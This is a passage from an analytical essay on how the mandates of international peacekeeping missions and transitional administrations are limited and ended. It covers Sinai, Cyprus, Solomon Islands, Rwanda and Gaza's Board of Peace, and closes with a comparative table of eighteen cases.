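Egypt, Israel and the United States fund the MFO in equal shares, and other governments add smaller sums. The MFO's *Origins* explains that this was supposed to give all three an active interest in how the force operates. Equal funding also makes expansion expensive for those who would have to approve it, since an extra battalion in Sinai would come partly out of the Egyptian and Israeli budgets. By contrast, when Security Council members vote for a new task, the whole UN shares the bill.

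The MFO's mandate in Sinai has no end date, and the force stays unless Egypt and Israel both agree to remove it. Either government can therefore keep it there against the other's wishes, much as Russia can keep the UN mission in Kosovo in place. This matters less in Sinai because the MFO governs nobody and because Egypt and Israel wrote the rule that binds them.

The MFO's mandate has, however, expanded by formal decision. When Israel left Gaza in 2005, the two governments agreed that Egypt could station border guards along its frontier with Gaza. They asked the MFO to check the guards' numbers, weapons and positions, which was similar to its existing work. MFO's *Our mission* records that the governments revised the terms in 2007, 2018 and 2021.

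The MFO faced a harder test when jihadist groups began fighting the Egyptian army in northern Sinai. In July 2015, Islamic State fighters briefly occupied the town of Sheikh Zuwaid. Egypt, with Israel's agreement, sent in more troops than the treaty allowed. The Middle East Institute's *Multinational Force Observers and Sinai Storm* asked how the MFO could verify limits that both sides had decided to exceed, when its main mission had become protecting itself. In 2016, the MFO moved most of its people to the quieter south. A force with a broader mandate to keep Sinai secure would probably have joined the fighting.

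*Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, credits the Sinai force's success to a fixed purpose, flexible methods and the support of the parties as its "owners". Parker, in *Peacekeeping in Israel and the Occupied Territories*, a US Army thesis, compares it with the multinational force that went to Beirut in 1982, and points to the commitment of two viable parties to a treaty. That commitment seems the deeper explanation. The Beirut force supported a government that controlled little of its own country, and it became a party to the civil war. It left in 1984, after bombers had killed 241 American and 58 French personnel in one morning. Lebanon did not have two sides that wanted the same peace, and well-drafted rules would not have changed that. The Sinai protocol is therefore good evidence about how to keep a force's role narrow when everyone it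 watches wants that, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

The force is still in place and had 1,165 personnel at the end of 2025, according to Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn (2026) in *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*. They come from fourteen countries. The American contingent is the largest, with 465 personnel according to MFO's *USA*. In October 2026 the MFO (2026) named Grant Motley of New Zealand as its next commander, with the approval of both governments.

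Those governments are on their worst terms in years. Middle East Eye's *Israel concerned about Egypt’s military buildup* reported that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had given Washington a list of what he considered serious Egyptian violations. In the autumn of 2026 his finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, warned that Israel would seize Sinai if Egypt attacked. President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi replied that Egypt had no territorial ambitions and that the treaty remained the only framework for relations, according to Al-Monitor's *Sisi says Egypt has no ‘territorial ambitions’ after Israel’s Smotrich threatens Sinai* (2026). The MFO presumably knows how many Egyptian tanks are in Sinai, but when DW asked about troop movements, it declined to comment because it reports its findings only to the two governments. Secrecy probably makes the governments more willing to admit inspectors,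 but it also leaves the public in both countries unable to tell whether an accusation is true.

### Cyprus: a small job with no end

A mandate can be narrow in scope and still last indefinitely. Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 with a constitution that shared power between Greek Cypriots and the smaller Turkish Cypriot community. The arrangement broke down in December 1963, and fighting spread. In March 1964 the Security Council created a force, UNFICYP, for three months. Its main tasks were to use its best efforts to prevent more fighting and to help restore law and order and normal life.

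In July 1974 officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus, aiming to unite the island with Greece. Turkey invaded and took more than a third of it. UNFICYP had neither the orders nor the strength to fight the Turkish army. Since then it has mainly patrolled a buffer zone about 180 kilometres long between the two sides, under the tasks the Security Council gave it in 1964. The UN also decides where people may build and farm in the zone, but it has not tried to govern anywhere else. UNFICYP has shrunk from more than 6,000 troops in 1964 to 735, with 60 police and 37 international civilians, according to Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn.

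UNFICYP's mandate lapses unless the Council renews it. The Council has done so for more than sixty years, and its members have little reason to vote against a cheap, quiet mission. The most recent vote, on 30 January 2026, was 13 to none, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and extended the force to 31 January 2027 (UN, 2026). Security Council Report's *Cyprus* (2026) describes broad support for the force among members, but they disagreed enough on other points that Britain had to revise its draft four times. The revisions left the core tasks unchanged, according to KiprInform's *UN Security Council renews Unficyp mandate in Cyprus until January 31 2027*.

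The Council relies on the consent of only one side, the internationally recognised government, which Greek Cypriots run. Turkey objected in January that the Council had again failed to get the Turkish Cypriots' consent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye criticizes UN renewal of Cyprus peacekeeping mandate* (2026). The Cypriot government considers the force essential "as long as the Turkish occupation continues" (Cyprus Mail's *Nicosia welcomes renewal of Unficyp mandate* (2026)). In practice, this makes the end of the occupation the condition for UNFICYP's exit, and the force can do nothing to bring that about.

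Critics of long missions often argue that a quiet ceasefire removes the pressure to settle. Cyprus looks like a good example. Hardly anyone has died along the ceasefire line in decades, and the south has become prosperous, so Greek Cypriots could reject a compromise and still live comfortably. When the two communities voted in April 2004 on a UN plan to reunite the island, about 65 percent of Turkish Cypriots accepted it, but 76 percent of Greek Cypriots rejected it.

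But the peacekeepers are to blame only if the two sides would have settled without them. The two sides fought in 1964, 1967 and 1974, and each round left them further apart. The tens of thousands of troops Turkey keeps in the north would probably deter a Greek Cypriot attack even if the UN left. The European Union's decision to admit Cyprus also explains the 2004 result more simply, because it removed more of the pressure to settle than UNFICYP did. Admission was already set for a week after the vote, whichever way it went, so Greek Cypriots lost little by voting no.

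Still, the criticism is probably partly right. The delay mostly hurts the 200,000 or so people who lost their homes in the 1970s, and they have little influence on the talks. Conditions on the island also keep changing under the ceasefire. Cyprus Mail's *UN Security Council renews Unficyp’s mandate* (2026) reports that in its January resolution the Council deplored unilateral actions in Varosha, a seaside district that Greek Cypriots fled in 1974, and regretted that an agreement about the village of Pyla was on hold. UN soldiers who tried to block unauthorised roadworks near Pyla in 2023 were outnumbered, and Turkish Cypriot personnel assaulted several of them. A night-watchman AI that only prevented wars might leave many disputes in this state, with no fighting and no settlement, while each side slowly tried to change the situation in its favour.

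### Solomon Islands: a parliament that could say no

The Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) had far wider tasks than either of these forces, and it eventually withdrew. Militias from the islands of Guadalcanal and Malaita had been fighting since 1998. One militia forced out the prime minister in 2000, and by 2003 gunmen were extorting money from the treasury. The government asked Australia for help. From 24 July 2003, about 2,200 soldiers, police and civilians arrived from Australia, New Zealand and several Pacific countries. They collected more than 3,000 guns, arrested militia leaders and placed advisers and managers in the finance ministry, courts and prisons.

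The National Parliament of Solomon Islands gave RAMSI its powers in the *Facilitation of International Assistance Act 2003*, passed a week before the mission landed. The Act let foreign troops and police use the powers of local police officers and whatever force was reasonably necessary for a "public purpose". It defined that term to include law and order, essential services, the courts and "supporting and developing Solomon Islands institutions", which could cover nearly anything a government does. Members of the mission had immunity from local courts for official acts, and the Act overrode every other law except the constitution.

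Section 23 of the Act set out how Parliament could end all this:

1. The governor-general publishes a notice that the government has asked for help. The Act applies to the mission only while this notice is in force.
2. In the three months before each anniversary of the notice, the government has to lay it before Parliament.
3. For three months after the anniversary, Parliament can pass a resolution annulling it.
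4. If Parliament does so, the mission's legal powers end 21 days later.

RAMSI stayed unless Parliament acted. This was the same default as in Kosovo, but in Solomon Islands the elected representatives of the people living under the mission could overrule it with a single vote.

The procedure had weaknesses. Section 23 gave members an opportunity to review the notice but, as a speaker told the National Parliament of Solomon Islands, did not strictly require them to take it. The procedure also gave members few options between accepting the mission as it was and ending it. Ministers could adjust some of the mission's privileges by regulation, but the Act barred them from using regulations to limit its police powers or its immunity. Members who disliked how RAMSI behaved therefore had to change the Act or threaten to expel the people keeping order in the capital.

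### The reviews of 2007 to 2009

The first serious dispute followed riots in April 2006, when crowds angry about the choice of a new prime minister burned much of the capital's Chinatown and RAMSI failed to stop them. Manasseh Sogavare took office soon afterwards and wanted an inquiry. He also wanted to make Julian Moti his attorney-general, but Australia was seeking Moti's extradition on child sex charges. In October RAMSI police, who were foreign officers with immunity from local courts, forced their way into the elected prime minister's office and searched it for evidence about how Moti had entered the country.

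In August 2007 Parliament unanimously agreed to Sogavare's request to review the notice, according to Scoop's *Parliament Unanimously Approves Ramsi Review*. The stated aim was to correct discrepancies in the 2003 text. Solomon Times reported Moti's advice to members that the Act did not mention the Pacific Islands Forum, the regional organisation whose backing RAMSI often cited. RAMSI officials publicly criticised the plan. Sogavare replied, in Scoop's *FIAA Review Is Our Sovereign Right*, that neither RAMSI nor the Forum could usurp Parliament's role. He was right about the law, though he had an obvious personal interest in weakening the mission.

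Parliament never annulled the notice, but it removed Sogavare in December 2007. The next government, under Derek Sikua, deported Moti to Australia. Australia's highest court stopped his prosecution in 2011 because Australian officials had helped with the deportation knowing it was unlawful.

Sikua's government was friendlier to RAMSI but still sent the notice to a committee for review in July 2008 (National Parliament of Solomon Islands, *Hansard 24.07.08*, 2008). Frank Kabui, a former judge who had surrendered his registered gun to RAMSI, wrote to the committee (National Parliament of Solomon Islands, *Inquiry into the Facilitation of International Assistance Notice*). He thought four sections of the Act were constitutionally defective but had decided not to challenge them because the country had needed the mission. RNZ reported that the committee made fifteen recommendations. One was to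 rearm some police units while RAMSI was still there to supervise, which addressed what would happen after the mission left.

Without a committee at work, the yearly review could amount to very little. WSWS's *Solomon Islands parliament rams through renewal of Australian-dominated RAMSI occupation* (2009) complained that the notice had gone through that July without any debate. WSWS, a socialist site that opposed the mission from the start, suspected Australian pressure. A more ordinary explanation is that RAMSI was popular. Its annual surveys regularly found that more than four in five people supported its presence.

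Parliament never used its power to annul, so nobody can be sure how much that power restrained RAMSI. It probably had some effect, because the mission needed the support of a majority of local politicians every year and could lose it. Neighbouring Papua New Guinea showed in 2005 that a host could end such a deployment, when its Supreme Court struck down the immunity of Australian police serving there and Australia brought them home within days. RAMSI's hosts could also see its police at work, unlike the diplomats who renew UN mandates from New York.

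RAMSI left in stages. In 2009 it agreed with the Solomon Islands government on goals for each area of its work. In 2013 the soldiers went home and the civilian advisers moved to ordinary aid programmes, leaving only the police. The police stayed until 30 June 2017, by which time some local officers carried guns again. Australia had spent well over A$2 billion and was glad to stop, so the withdrawal owed at least as much to Australia's wishes as to those of the Solomon Islands Parliament.

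Rioters burned Chinatown again in November 2021, a relapse like East Timor's in 2006. Australian police returned within about a day, at the request of Sogavare, who was prime minister again, and under an ordinary treaty between the two countries. Australia was dismayed when he signed a security agreement with China a few months later, but his ability to do so showed that his government was no longer under Australian supervision.

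### Rwanda: a narrow mandate during a genocide

Rwanda is part of the case against valuing narrow mandates for their own sake. On 5 October 1993, two days after the battle in Mogadishu, the Security Council created a mission for Rwanda, UNAMIR. The Hutu-led government had just made peace with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi exiles. Their agreement called for an international force to guarantee security throughout the country, but the Council, with Somalia in mind, authorised UNAMIR to monitor the ceasefire and contribute to security in and around the capital, Kigali. UNAMIR's commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had wanted about 4,500 troops, but the Council capped the force at 2,548.

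On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, probably to kill them. He planned to seize the weapons within 36 hours. UN headquarters judged that a raid would exceed the mandate and forbade it. It told him to take the information to Rwanda's president, whose associates were behind the plan.

The president died on 6 April when somebody shot down his plane, and the killing started that night. The next day Rwandan soldiers murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers who were guarding her. Belgium withdrew its battalion, the best equipped in the force. On 11 April Belgian troops left a school where about 2,000 people had taken shelter with them, and Rwandan soldiers and militiamen killed most of those people within hours.

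On 20 April Boutros-Ghali gave the Council three options: reinforce UNAMIR massively and let it use force to stop the killing, cut it to 270 people who would try to arrange a ceasefire, or withdraw it. The Council unanimously chose to cut it to 270. Rwanda was one of the fifteen members that year, so the government directing the genocide had a seat and a vote. On 17 May the Council reversed itself and authorised 5,500 troops to protect civilians, but governments were slow to provide them.

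| Date in 1994 | Authorised | In Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | 2,548 | About 2,500 |
| 21 April | 270 | About 1,500, and about 450 by mid-May |
| 17 May | 5,500 | About 450 |
| 25 July | 5,500 | About 550 |

By the last of these dates the genocide was over, because the Rwandan Patriotic Front had won the war. About 800,000 people were dead.

Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, led an independent inquiry for the UN, which reported in December 1999. The panel blamed the failure mainly on a lack of resources and will. It also criticised the mandate, which was based on the assumption that the peace process would succeed and included no plan in case it failed. It faulted headquarters for its response to the January cable, and the Council for cutting the force after the killing began. The panel thought that even 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit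 the massacres.

UNAMIR did well if judged only by whether it stayed within its limits. Its commander obeyed when headquarters read his mandate narrowly, its overseers controlled its size, and the governments that had lent troops could take them back. People had wanted these limits after Somalia, and in Rwanda they all worked. The power to recall troops, which had stopped the hunt for Aideed, also let a government withdraw the soldiers who were guarding that school.

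One reply is that the wording of the mandate mattered less than what governments were willing to do. On 9 April headquarters told Dallaire that he could go beyond his mandate at his discretion if evacuating foreigners required it. France, Belgium and Italy flew in over a thousand soldiers for the same purpose and withdrew them once the foreigners were out. So the mandate could be loosened within days when governments cared about the people in danger. The few hundred peacekeepers who stayed sheltered perhaps 20,000 people in Kigali's stadium and other sites, even though their mandate barely mentioned protection. Dallaire's draft rules of engagement even allowed force to prevent crimes against humanity. Broad wording also does not guarantee action. In eastern Congo, UN troops with permission to protect people have stayed in their bases.

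This reply is mostly right about April, when governments refused to send soldiers and a differently worded mandate would not have changed that. It is less convincing about January. Dallaire had troops and was ready to use them, but headquarters stopped him, citing the mandate. Officials there feared another Somalia and might have found a different reason, but a clear power to seize weapons would have made refusal harder to justify. The mandate also shaped the force, since governments had sent men and equipment for watching a ceasefire. Several contingents arrived without enough ammunition or working vehicles to do more.

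## The Board of Peace in Gaza: a temporary mandate and a permanent charter

In October 2025 a ceasefire stopped most of the fighting between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that governs Gaza, after two years of war. The ceasefire was the first step in a 20-point plan by US President Donald Trump. On 17 November the UN Security Council endorsed the plan in *Resolution 2803* (2025) and welcomed the establishment of a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee Gaza's government and reconstruction. Unlike UNAMIR, which took its orders from UN headquarters, the Board is outside the UN.

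The Board did not exist yet when the Council welcomed it. Its charter came into force on 22 January 2026 and describes a much larger and longer-lasting organisation than the one the Council had welcomed.

### What the Council authorised

Under Resolution 2803, the Board is a "transitional administration". It supervises a committee of Palestinian technocrats who are supposed to run Gaza's public services, and it organises rebuilding, aid, and movement in and out of the territory. States working with the Board may set up an International Stabilization Force, which can use "all necessary measures" to disarm armed groups, secure the borders, protect civilians and train a new Palestinian police force. Voluntary contributions pay for all of this work.

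The Council limited the authority to Gaza, and it lapses on 31 December 2027 unless the Council extends it. The Board must report in writing every six months. The limits on tasks are much looser, because the Board and the force may take on any additional tasks necessary to support the plan. Their work could therefore grow a great deal without another Council vote.

The resolution also provides for the Board to stay until the Palestinian Authority, which runs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed its reform program" and can take back control of Gaza securely. It does not specify who judges this. In the legal analysis *The Security Council as Architect?*, Southey (2025) reads the resolution as leaving that judgment to the Board, and contrasts Gaza with East Timor, where people had voted for independence before the UN took over. The deadline offers some protection, because the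 Board's authority can expire even if nobody certifies the reforms. But Israeli troops hold most of the territory, so the end of the Board's mandate would not necessarily put Palestinians in charge.

### The charter's terms

The Times of Israel published the charter a few days before the signing ceremony (Magid, *Full text*). The charter does not mention Gaza. The table compares its main terms with those of the resolution.

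| | Resolution 2803 | Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Gaza | Any area "affected or threatened by conflict" |
| Expiry rule | Lapses on 31 December 2027 unless the Council extends it | The Board dissolves at the end of each odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it by 21 November |
| Reports | From the Board to the Council, every six months | From the Executive Board to the member states, every quarter |
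| Membership | No criteria | States that the chairman invites |
| Decisions | No procedure | A majority of member states, if the chairman approves |
| Interpretation | Nobody named | The chairman |
| Amendment | A new Council resolution, which a permanent member can veto | Two-thirds of members, or all of them for the main chapters, if the chairman confirms |
| Replacing the chairman | No procedure | Only if he resigns, or if the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapable |

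The chairman picks the members of the Executive Board and can dismiss them, so they are unlikely to declare him incapable against his will. He can veto their decisions at any time, issue directives on behalf of the organisation without a vote, and choose his own successor. The charter appoints Trump by name rather than as president of the United States, and a US official confirmed that he could remain chairman after leaving the White House (The Globe Post, 2026).

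Member states serve terms of up to three years, which the chairman can renew. The limit does not apply to a state that pays more than $1 billion in cash in the first year. Two-thirds of the members can stop the chairman from expelling a member, and any member can leave immediately or decline to contribute money or take part in a mission. Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026) nevertheless concludes that Trump has "virtually complete control" over the Board's composition and decisions. He had already withdrawn Canada's invitation after a speech by its prime minister.

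Article 7 makes the chairman "the final authority regarding the meaning, interpretation, and application of this Charter". This resembles the clause that led to the Bonn powers in Bosnia, but it covers only the charter and disputes inside the organisation. Neither the charter nor Resolution 2803 lets Trump decide what the resolution means.

### Two deadlines at the end of 2027

The Security Council's authorization and the Board's charter both have a deadline at the end of 2027. The Council must vote to extend the authorization, but the Board's chairman can renew the organisation on his own, and he has to decide about six weeks before the Council's deadline.

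If Trump renewed the Board and Russia then vetoed an extension of the mandate, the Board would lose its authority over Gaza, and the force would lose the Council's permission to fight there. But the Council limited only the authority it granted, so the Board would keep its staff, bank accounts, members and chairman, and it could look for work in other conflicts.

Unlike the Board of Peace, the UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor were parts of the UN, and the Secretary-General chose the people who ran them. The League's trustees are a closer parallel to the Board, since they were governments whose leaders the League could not replace.

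Under this arrangement, the Council cannot appoint a different chairman or overrule one of his decisions from within the Board. It could narrow or end the mandate, but the United States can veto either step until the authorization expires at the end of 2027. Extending it beyond then would require a new vote, which Russia or China, both critics of the Board, could block. A Council that is broadly satisfied but wants better safeguards could demand them as a condition of renewal.

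The charter's worldwide remit also gives the Board limited power. As Just Security points out, the Board cannot compel states to do anything, and it would need a new Security Council decision or the host state's consent to send troops outside Gaza. Although the organisation may be permanent, so far it has permission to help govern only Gaza for two years.

There is a legal argument that the resolution limits the organisation too. Moitra, in *The Charter of the Board of Peace*, asks which text founded the Board. If the resolution did, the charter is only a set of internal rules, and the parts that go beyond Gaza are probably invalid. The Council welcomed the Board before any charter existed, which supports this view. But UN resolutions that create organisations usually set out their membership and voting rules in detail, and this one leaves such matters to the participating states. The view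 that the charter founded the Board seems stronger, because the Council could have confined the organisation to Gaza explicitly, or waited to see the charter before voting, if it had wanted that limit.

### Who answers for harm

It is unclear whom victims could sue if a soldier in the new force shot a civilian or a Board project demolished a home. *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (The Global, 2026), by the legal scholar Janelle Diller, finds few safeguards in the resolution and serious uncertainty about the Board's legal status, which affects who is responsible for harm and which law applies. Diller argues that the states acting through the Board, and the UN itself, may be liable for harm attributable to them.

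The Board's legal status matters, Moitra explains, because an international organisation is legally separate from its members and normally answers for its own acts, so governments can use one to shield themselves. But an international organisation must be able to form a will of its own, and it is doubtful that the Board can when every decision needs one man's approval. Its status became less clear in June 2026, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that the administration would turn the Board into an international nongovernmental organisation.

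The Board may also end up judging claims against itself. *The Board of Peace's "creative ambiguities"* (2026), from the French research institute IRIS, describes a draft Board resolution that The Guardian revealed in June. The draft would protect the Board's officials and the force from arrest or trial in Palestinian courts, and the Board would rule on claims for damage, injury or death. It is not clear whether the Board adopted it. Immunity is normal for international missions, but even UNMIK eventually let people complain to an advisory panel.

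In *A Veto You Can't See*, a commentary published by JURIST, the journalist Ayesha Naz asks whether the Council may lend its enforcement powers to a body it did not create and cannot review. She wants the General Assembly to put the question to the International Court of Justice, and the Council's elected members to refuse to support any similar body unless it has financial disclosure, open appointments and a sunset clause.

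Some of this criticism goes too far. The Council has often authorised forces that it did not command, including the American-led coalition in Somalia, whose mandate had no end date. Resolution 2803 already has a sunset clause, and the Board has to report. The arrangement is new because the Council gave the supervision of a whole territory's government to an organisation under one person's control, with no Palestinian guaranteed a place in its leadership. The Board of Peace's own page, *Gaza Executive Board*, lists fourteen members, including Turkish, Qatari and Egyptian officials and an Israeli-Cypriot businessman, but no Palestinian.

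### The case for a new body

The supporters' basic argument, set out in the charter's preamble, is that peace requires "the courage to depart from approaches and institutions that have too often failed". The preamble also contains the complaint that peace-building too often creates "perpetual dependency". Bosnia, where foreign supervision has continued for thirty-one years after the war, suggests that this complaint has some merit.

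Supporters also thought there was no time to design something better. Many governments that disliked the resolution voted for it because they feared that the war would resume. Sierra Leone's representative told the Council that the Palestinians' right to self-determination could not be conditional, and then voted yes. Panama's representative said that "the perfect is the enemy of the good", according to Southey. Russia had circulated an alternative that would have used ordinary UN peacekeeping. It abstained instead of vetoing the American text, citing the support of the Palestinian Authority and many Arab and Muslim states for that text.

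In *The Board of Peace*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Wisdorff reports the argument that no other available framework had comparable political leverage or potential resources. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates joined the Board. The European Union supports the resolution but declined to join because it doubted that the Board's charter was compatible with the UN Charter. On the Israeli side, JCFA's *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan* welcomes the link between Israeli withdrawal and verified disarmament, which Israel might not have trusted a UN force to respect.

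This is a good argument for passing an imperfect resolution in November 2025, but not for giving the organisation a worldwide remit or a chairman who can stay for life, since neither would get aid or police into Gaza any sooner. Supporters might reply that the Board's leverage over Israel depends on Trump personally. There is some evidence for that, but the leverage comes mainly from the office of president, which is a reason for his chairmanship to end when his presidency does.

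The force for Gaza has also not deployed as quickly as promised. It had not entered the territory after a year, whereas the UN force in Eastern Slavonia was at full strength about four months after the Council approved it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Serbs and Croatia had already agreed on what would happen in Eastern Slavonia, and a UN force might have got no further in Gaza.

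### Gaza in 2026

By February the Board had been promised money and troops. At its first meeting, governments pledged about $17 billion, including $10 billion from the United States. Indonesia, Morocco, Kazakhstan, Kosovo and Albania offered soldiers, but Indonesia, which had made the largest offer, put it on hold after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. IRIS, citing a Financial Times investigation from May, reports that only about $23 million had arrived, from Morocco and the Emirates. That money paid for the office of Nickolay Mladenov, the former UN envoy who is the Board's High Representative for Gaza, and the salaries of Palestinian administrators waiting in Egypt. Estimates of the cost of rebuilding Gaza run as high as $70 billion.

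The Board's first report to the Council, in May, said the guns had "largely fallen silent" (Ynetnews). The report called Hamas "the principal obstacle" to the next phase (Blackburn, 2026, *Hamas to blame for lack of progress on phase two of ceasefire*). Mladenov also presented a roadmap that made disarmament a precondition for reconstruction. IRIS objects that Resolution 2803 contains no such sequence, and that the Board was redefining its mandate without a Council vote. The roadmap gave the Board no new powers, but it could keep people in tents until Hamas gave up its weapons. Trump's original plan had at least allowed work to go ahead in areas Hamas did not control.

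On 30 July Hamas and the other Palestinian factions agreed to disarm permanently, under verification, and to hand over to the Palestinian committee. Israel had approved a small first deployment of the force that month, but then suspended its approval. An Israeli official said that the Board's 15-point agreement with Hamas contradicted secret understandings between Israel and the United States (Ravid, 2026, *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment*). If the official is right, the limits on the Board's work depend partly on a third set of terms, which the Council has presumably never seen.

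By November the Board had accused both Israel and Hamas, in its second report, of failing to keep their commitments (Cornwell, 2026, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*). Israel was still keeping the Palestinian committee out and had not approved arrangements for training and deploying the new police. *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) quotes the report's warning that after a collapse "there would be no road map to return to". The report was more candid than one might expect, given that the Board was reporting on itself and Israel is a member.

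Four days later, a source close to the Board said that the Board would "return the keys to the UN" unless Israel helped to remove Hamas by agreement or removed it by force, according to i24NEWS's *Board of Peace threatens to return Gaza oversight to UN* (2026). The story relies on that one unnamed source. Resolution 2803 has no procedure for such a handover, and the UN has no administration ready to take over, so the threat was probably meant to pressure Israel. The White House said on 30 November that Trump remained committed to the Board's full agenda, according to Xinhua's *Trump meets Gaza "Board of Peace" members amid stalled peace plan* (2026).

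Pressure from Washington had some effect. On 29 November Israel's security cabinet approved an initial deployment, and Israel signed an agreement on the force's legal status. The next day Mladenov told the Security Council that the factions' promise to disarm was still untested, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. Board officials had once envisioned 20,000 personnel, but on 3 December the force's American commander, General Jasper Jeffers, announced that up to 500 would enter Rafah, a ruined city under Israeli control, within 60 days.

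So far, the main restraints on the Board have come from Israel, which controls entry to Gaza, and from donors who have not paid. The Council's deadline and the chairman's broad powers have had little chance to affect events. Hamas still rules almost all of Gaza's two million people, and Israel bombs the territory nearly every day.

Israel is also trying to narrow the force's mandate. Its Foreign Ministry said the force's only mission would be to disarm Hamas. Cornwell (2026), in *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*, noted that this leaves out protecting aid and training police. Jeffers described the task more broadly, as establishing "security and control" as well as helping with disarmament. Disarmament cannot start yet, because the agreement with Hamas requires a two-week ceasefire first, which Israel has refused. Ravid reported that Prime Minister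 Benjamin Netanyahu might lose office within days, so a new Israeli government may decide what the force can do.

As of early December 2026, the Board had not governed anyone in Gaza, so it is too early to tell whether it would keep to the Council's mandate or give up its authority on time.

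## What the cases share, and what data on all missions add

The table below compares eighteen interventions, from the League's mandates to the Board of Peace, using the same six questions as for Somalia. The last column gives the result so far.

| Case | Who could widen the mandate | Who interpreted it | If nobody decided | Who judged the work done | Money and force | Refusal or appeal | Result |
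|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, UNITAF, 1992-93 | Security Council | American generals | Continued | Its own commander | United States | None in law | Stayed narrow, left in five months |
| Somalia, UNOSOM II, 1993-95 | Security Council | Council and head of mission | Lapsed | Council | UN members, lenders of troops | None in law | Grew, shrank, left |
| Iraq, 1920-32 | League, if Britain agreed | Britain | Continued | League, on British evidence | Britain | Petitions sent through Britain | Ended when Britain wanted |
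| South West Africa, 1920-90 | League, later UN, with South Africa | South Africa, against the court's view | Continued | UN, which South Africa ignored | South Africa | Petitions, then war | Trustee stayed long after its dismissal |
| Palau, 1947-94 | Security Council, with an American veto | United States | Continued | Trusteeship Council, after a local vote | United States | Voters could reject the terms of exit | Ended after 47 years |
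| Somaliland, 1950-60 | General Assembly and Italy | Italy, with three states watching | Ended on a fixed date | Nobody had to | Italy | Petitions | Ended five months early |
| Namibia, UNTAG, 1989-90 | Security Council | Head of mission | Ended after twelve months | Head of mission, stage by stage | UN members, lenders of troops | Voters chose the next government | Stayed narrow, left on time |
| Congo, ONUC, 1960-64 | Security Council | Secretary-General | Continued, but its funds lapsed | Secretary-General | UN members, some of whom refused to pay | Government had invited it | Grew, left after four years |
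| Congo, MONUC and MONUSCO, since 1999 | Security Council | The mission | Lapses | Council | UN members, lenders of troops | Government can ask it to leave | Grew, still there |
| Bosnia, High Representative, since 1995 | In practice he could, with foreign backing | High Representative | Continues | Steering Board | Western governments, NATO | No appeal against dismissal | Grew, still there |
| Kosovo, UNMIK, since 1999 | Security Council | UNMIK | Continues | Council, with five vetoes | UN members, NATO-led troops | Advisory panel only | Stopped governing in 2008, still there |
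| East Timor, UNTAET, 1999-2002 | Security Council | Head of mission | Lapsed | Council, at an elected assembly's request | UN members, lenders of troops | No veto, but growing local control | Left in 31 months |
| Eastern Slavonia, UNTAES, 1996-98 | Security Council | Administrator | Lapsed, after two years at most | Secretary-General and Council | UN members, lenders of troops | Both sides had agreed to it | Left on time |
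| Sinai, MFO, since 1982 | Egypt and Israel together | Egypt and Israel | Continues | Egypt and Israel together | Egypt, Israel, United States | The two governments can dismiss it | Stayed narrow, still there |
| Cyprus, UNFICYP, since 1964 | Security Council | UN officials | Lapses | Council | UN members, lenders of troops | Only one side's consent counts | Stayed narrow, still there |
| Solomon Islands, RAMSI, 2003-17 | Parliament | RAMSI, under a local law | Continued | Australia and the local government | Mainly Australia | Parliament could end it every year | Wide tasks, left after 14 years |
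| Rwanda, UNAMIR, 1993-96 | Security Council | UN headquarters | Lapsed | Council | UN members, lenders of troops | Government consented, victims had no say | Stayed narrow during a genocide |
| Gaza, Board of Peace, since 2025 | Council, and the Board for "necessary" tasks | The Board, in practice | Lapses at the end of 2027 | Unclear, probably the Board | Donors, with Israel controlling entry | None | Not yet governing |

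### Which limits helped interveners leave

Nine of these mandates continued unless somebody ended them, and nine lapsed or had a fixed end. Three in each group are still in force, so the expiry rule alone did not determine whether an intervener left, but it may have affected how long leaving took. The six mandates with end dates that are now over all ended within ten years, five of them within three. Of the six open-ended mandates that are over, only those of UNITAF and ONUC ended in less than ten years, and ONUC had run out of money.

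The real effect is probably smaller than that. Setting a date is easy when everyone already knows what will happen on it, as in Namibia. In Cyprus and today's Congo, the Security Council keeps renewing the mandate, so the date has mainly guaranteed a regular debate. The two-year limit in Eastern Slavonia worked better because the parties had agreed that the mandate would end then.

It also matters who interprets the mandate, though an interpreter separate from the intervener does not always favour restraint. Egypt and Israel have kept the Sinai force's job small, but the International Court of Justice's opinion on the Congo made broad readings easier to defend. In Somalia, American generals interpreted their own mandate and still read it narrowly. In Rwanda, a separate interpreter read the mandate cautiously, and the militias kept their weapons.

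An agreed outcome is the clearest difference between the interventions that finished on time and the others. Somaliland, Namibia, East Timor and Eastern Slavonia had one, while Kosovo and Cyprus did not and still have their missions. There are exceptions. Egypt and Israel settled their border decades ago but keep the Sinai force because they find it useful, and UNOSOM II withdrew from Somalia with nothing settled because governments had given up.

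The four interventions with an agreed outcome also had a government ready to take over, so it is hard to separate their effects. A successor government makes it possible for the outsiders to leave, but it may not cope. Iraq, the Congo in 1964, East Timor and Solomon Islands all had their own governments when the outsiders left, and serious violence followed in each, from weeks to years later.

Outside control of money and troops is the hardest limit for an intervener to argue its way around. It ended UNOSOM II and helped end ONUC, though in Rwanda it took soldiers away from people they were guarding. It doesn't constrain an intervener that funds itself, as South Africa did.

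The host's power to refuse worked in Sinai, and it probably made RAMSI more careful in Solomon Islands. But this power normally belongs to the host's government, and sometimes people need protection from their government. A rule that let every host expel its peacekeepers would have helped the organisers of the Rwandan genocide.

### How often mandates grow

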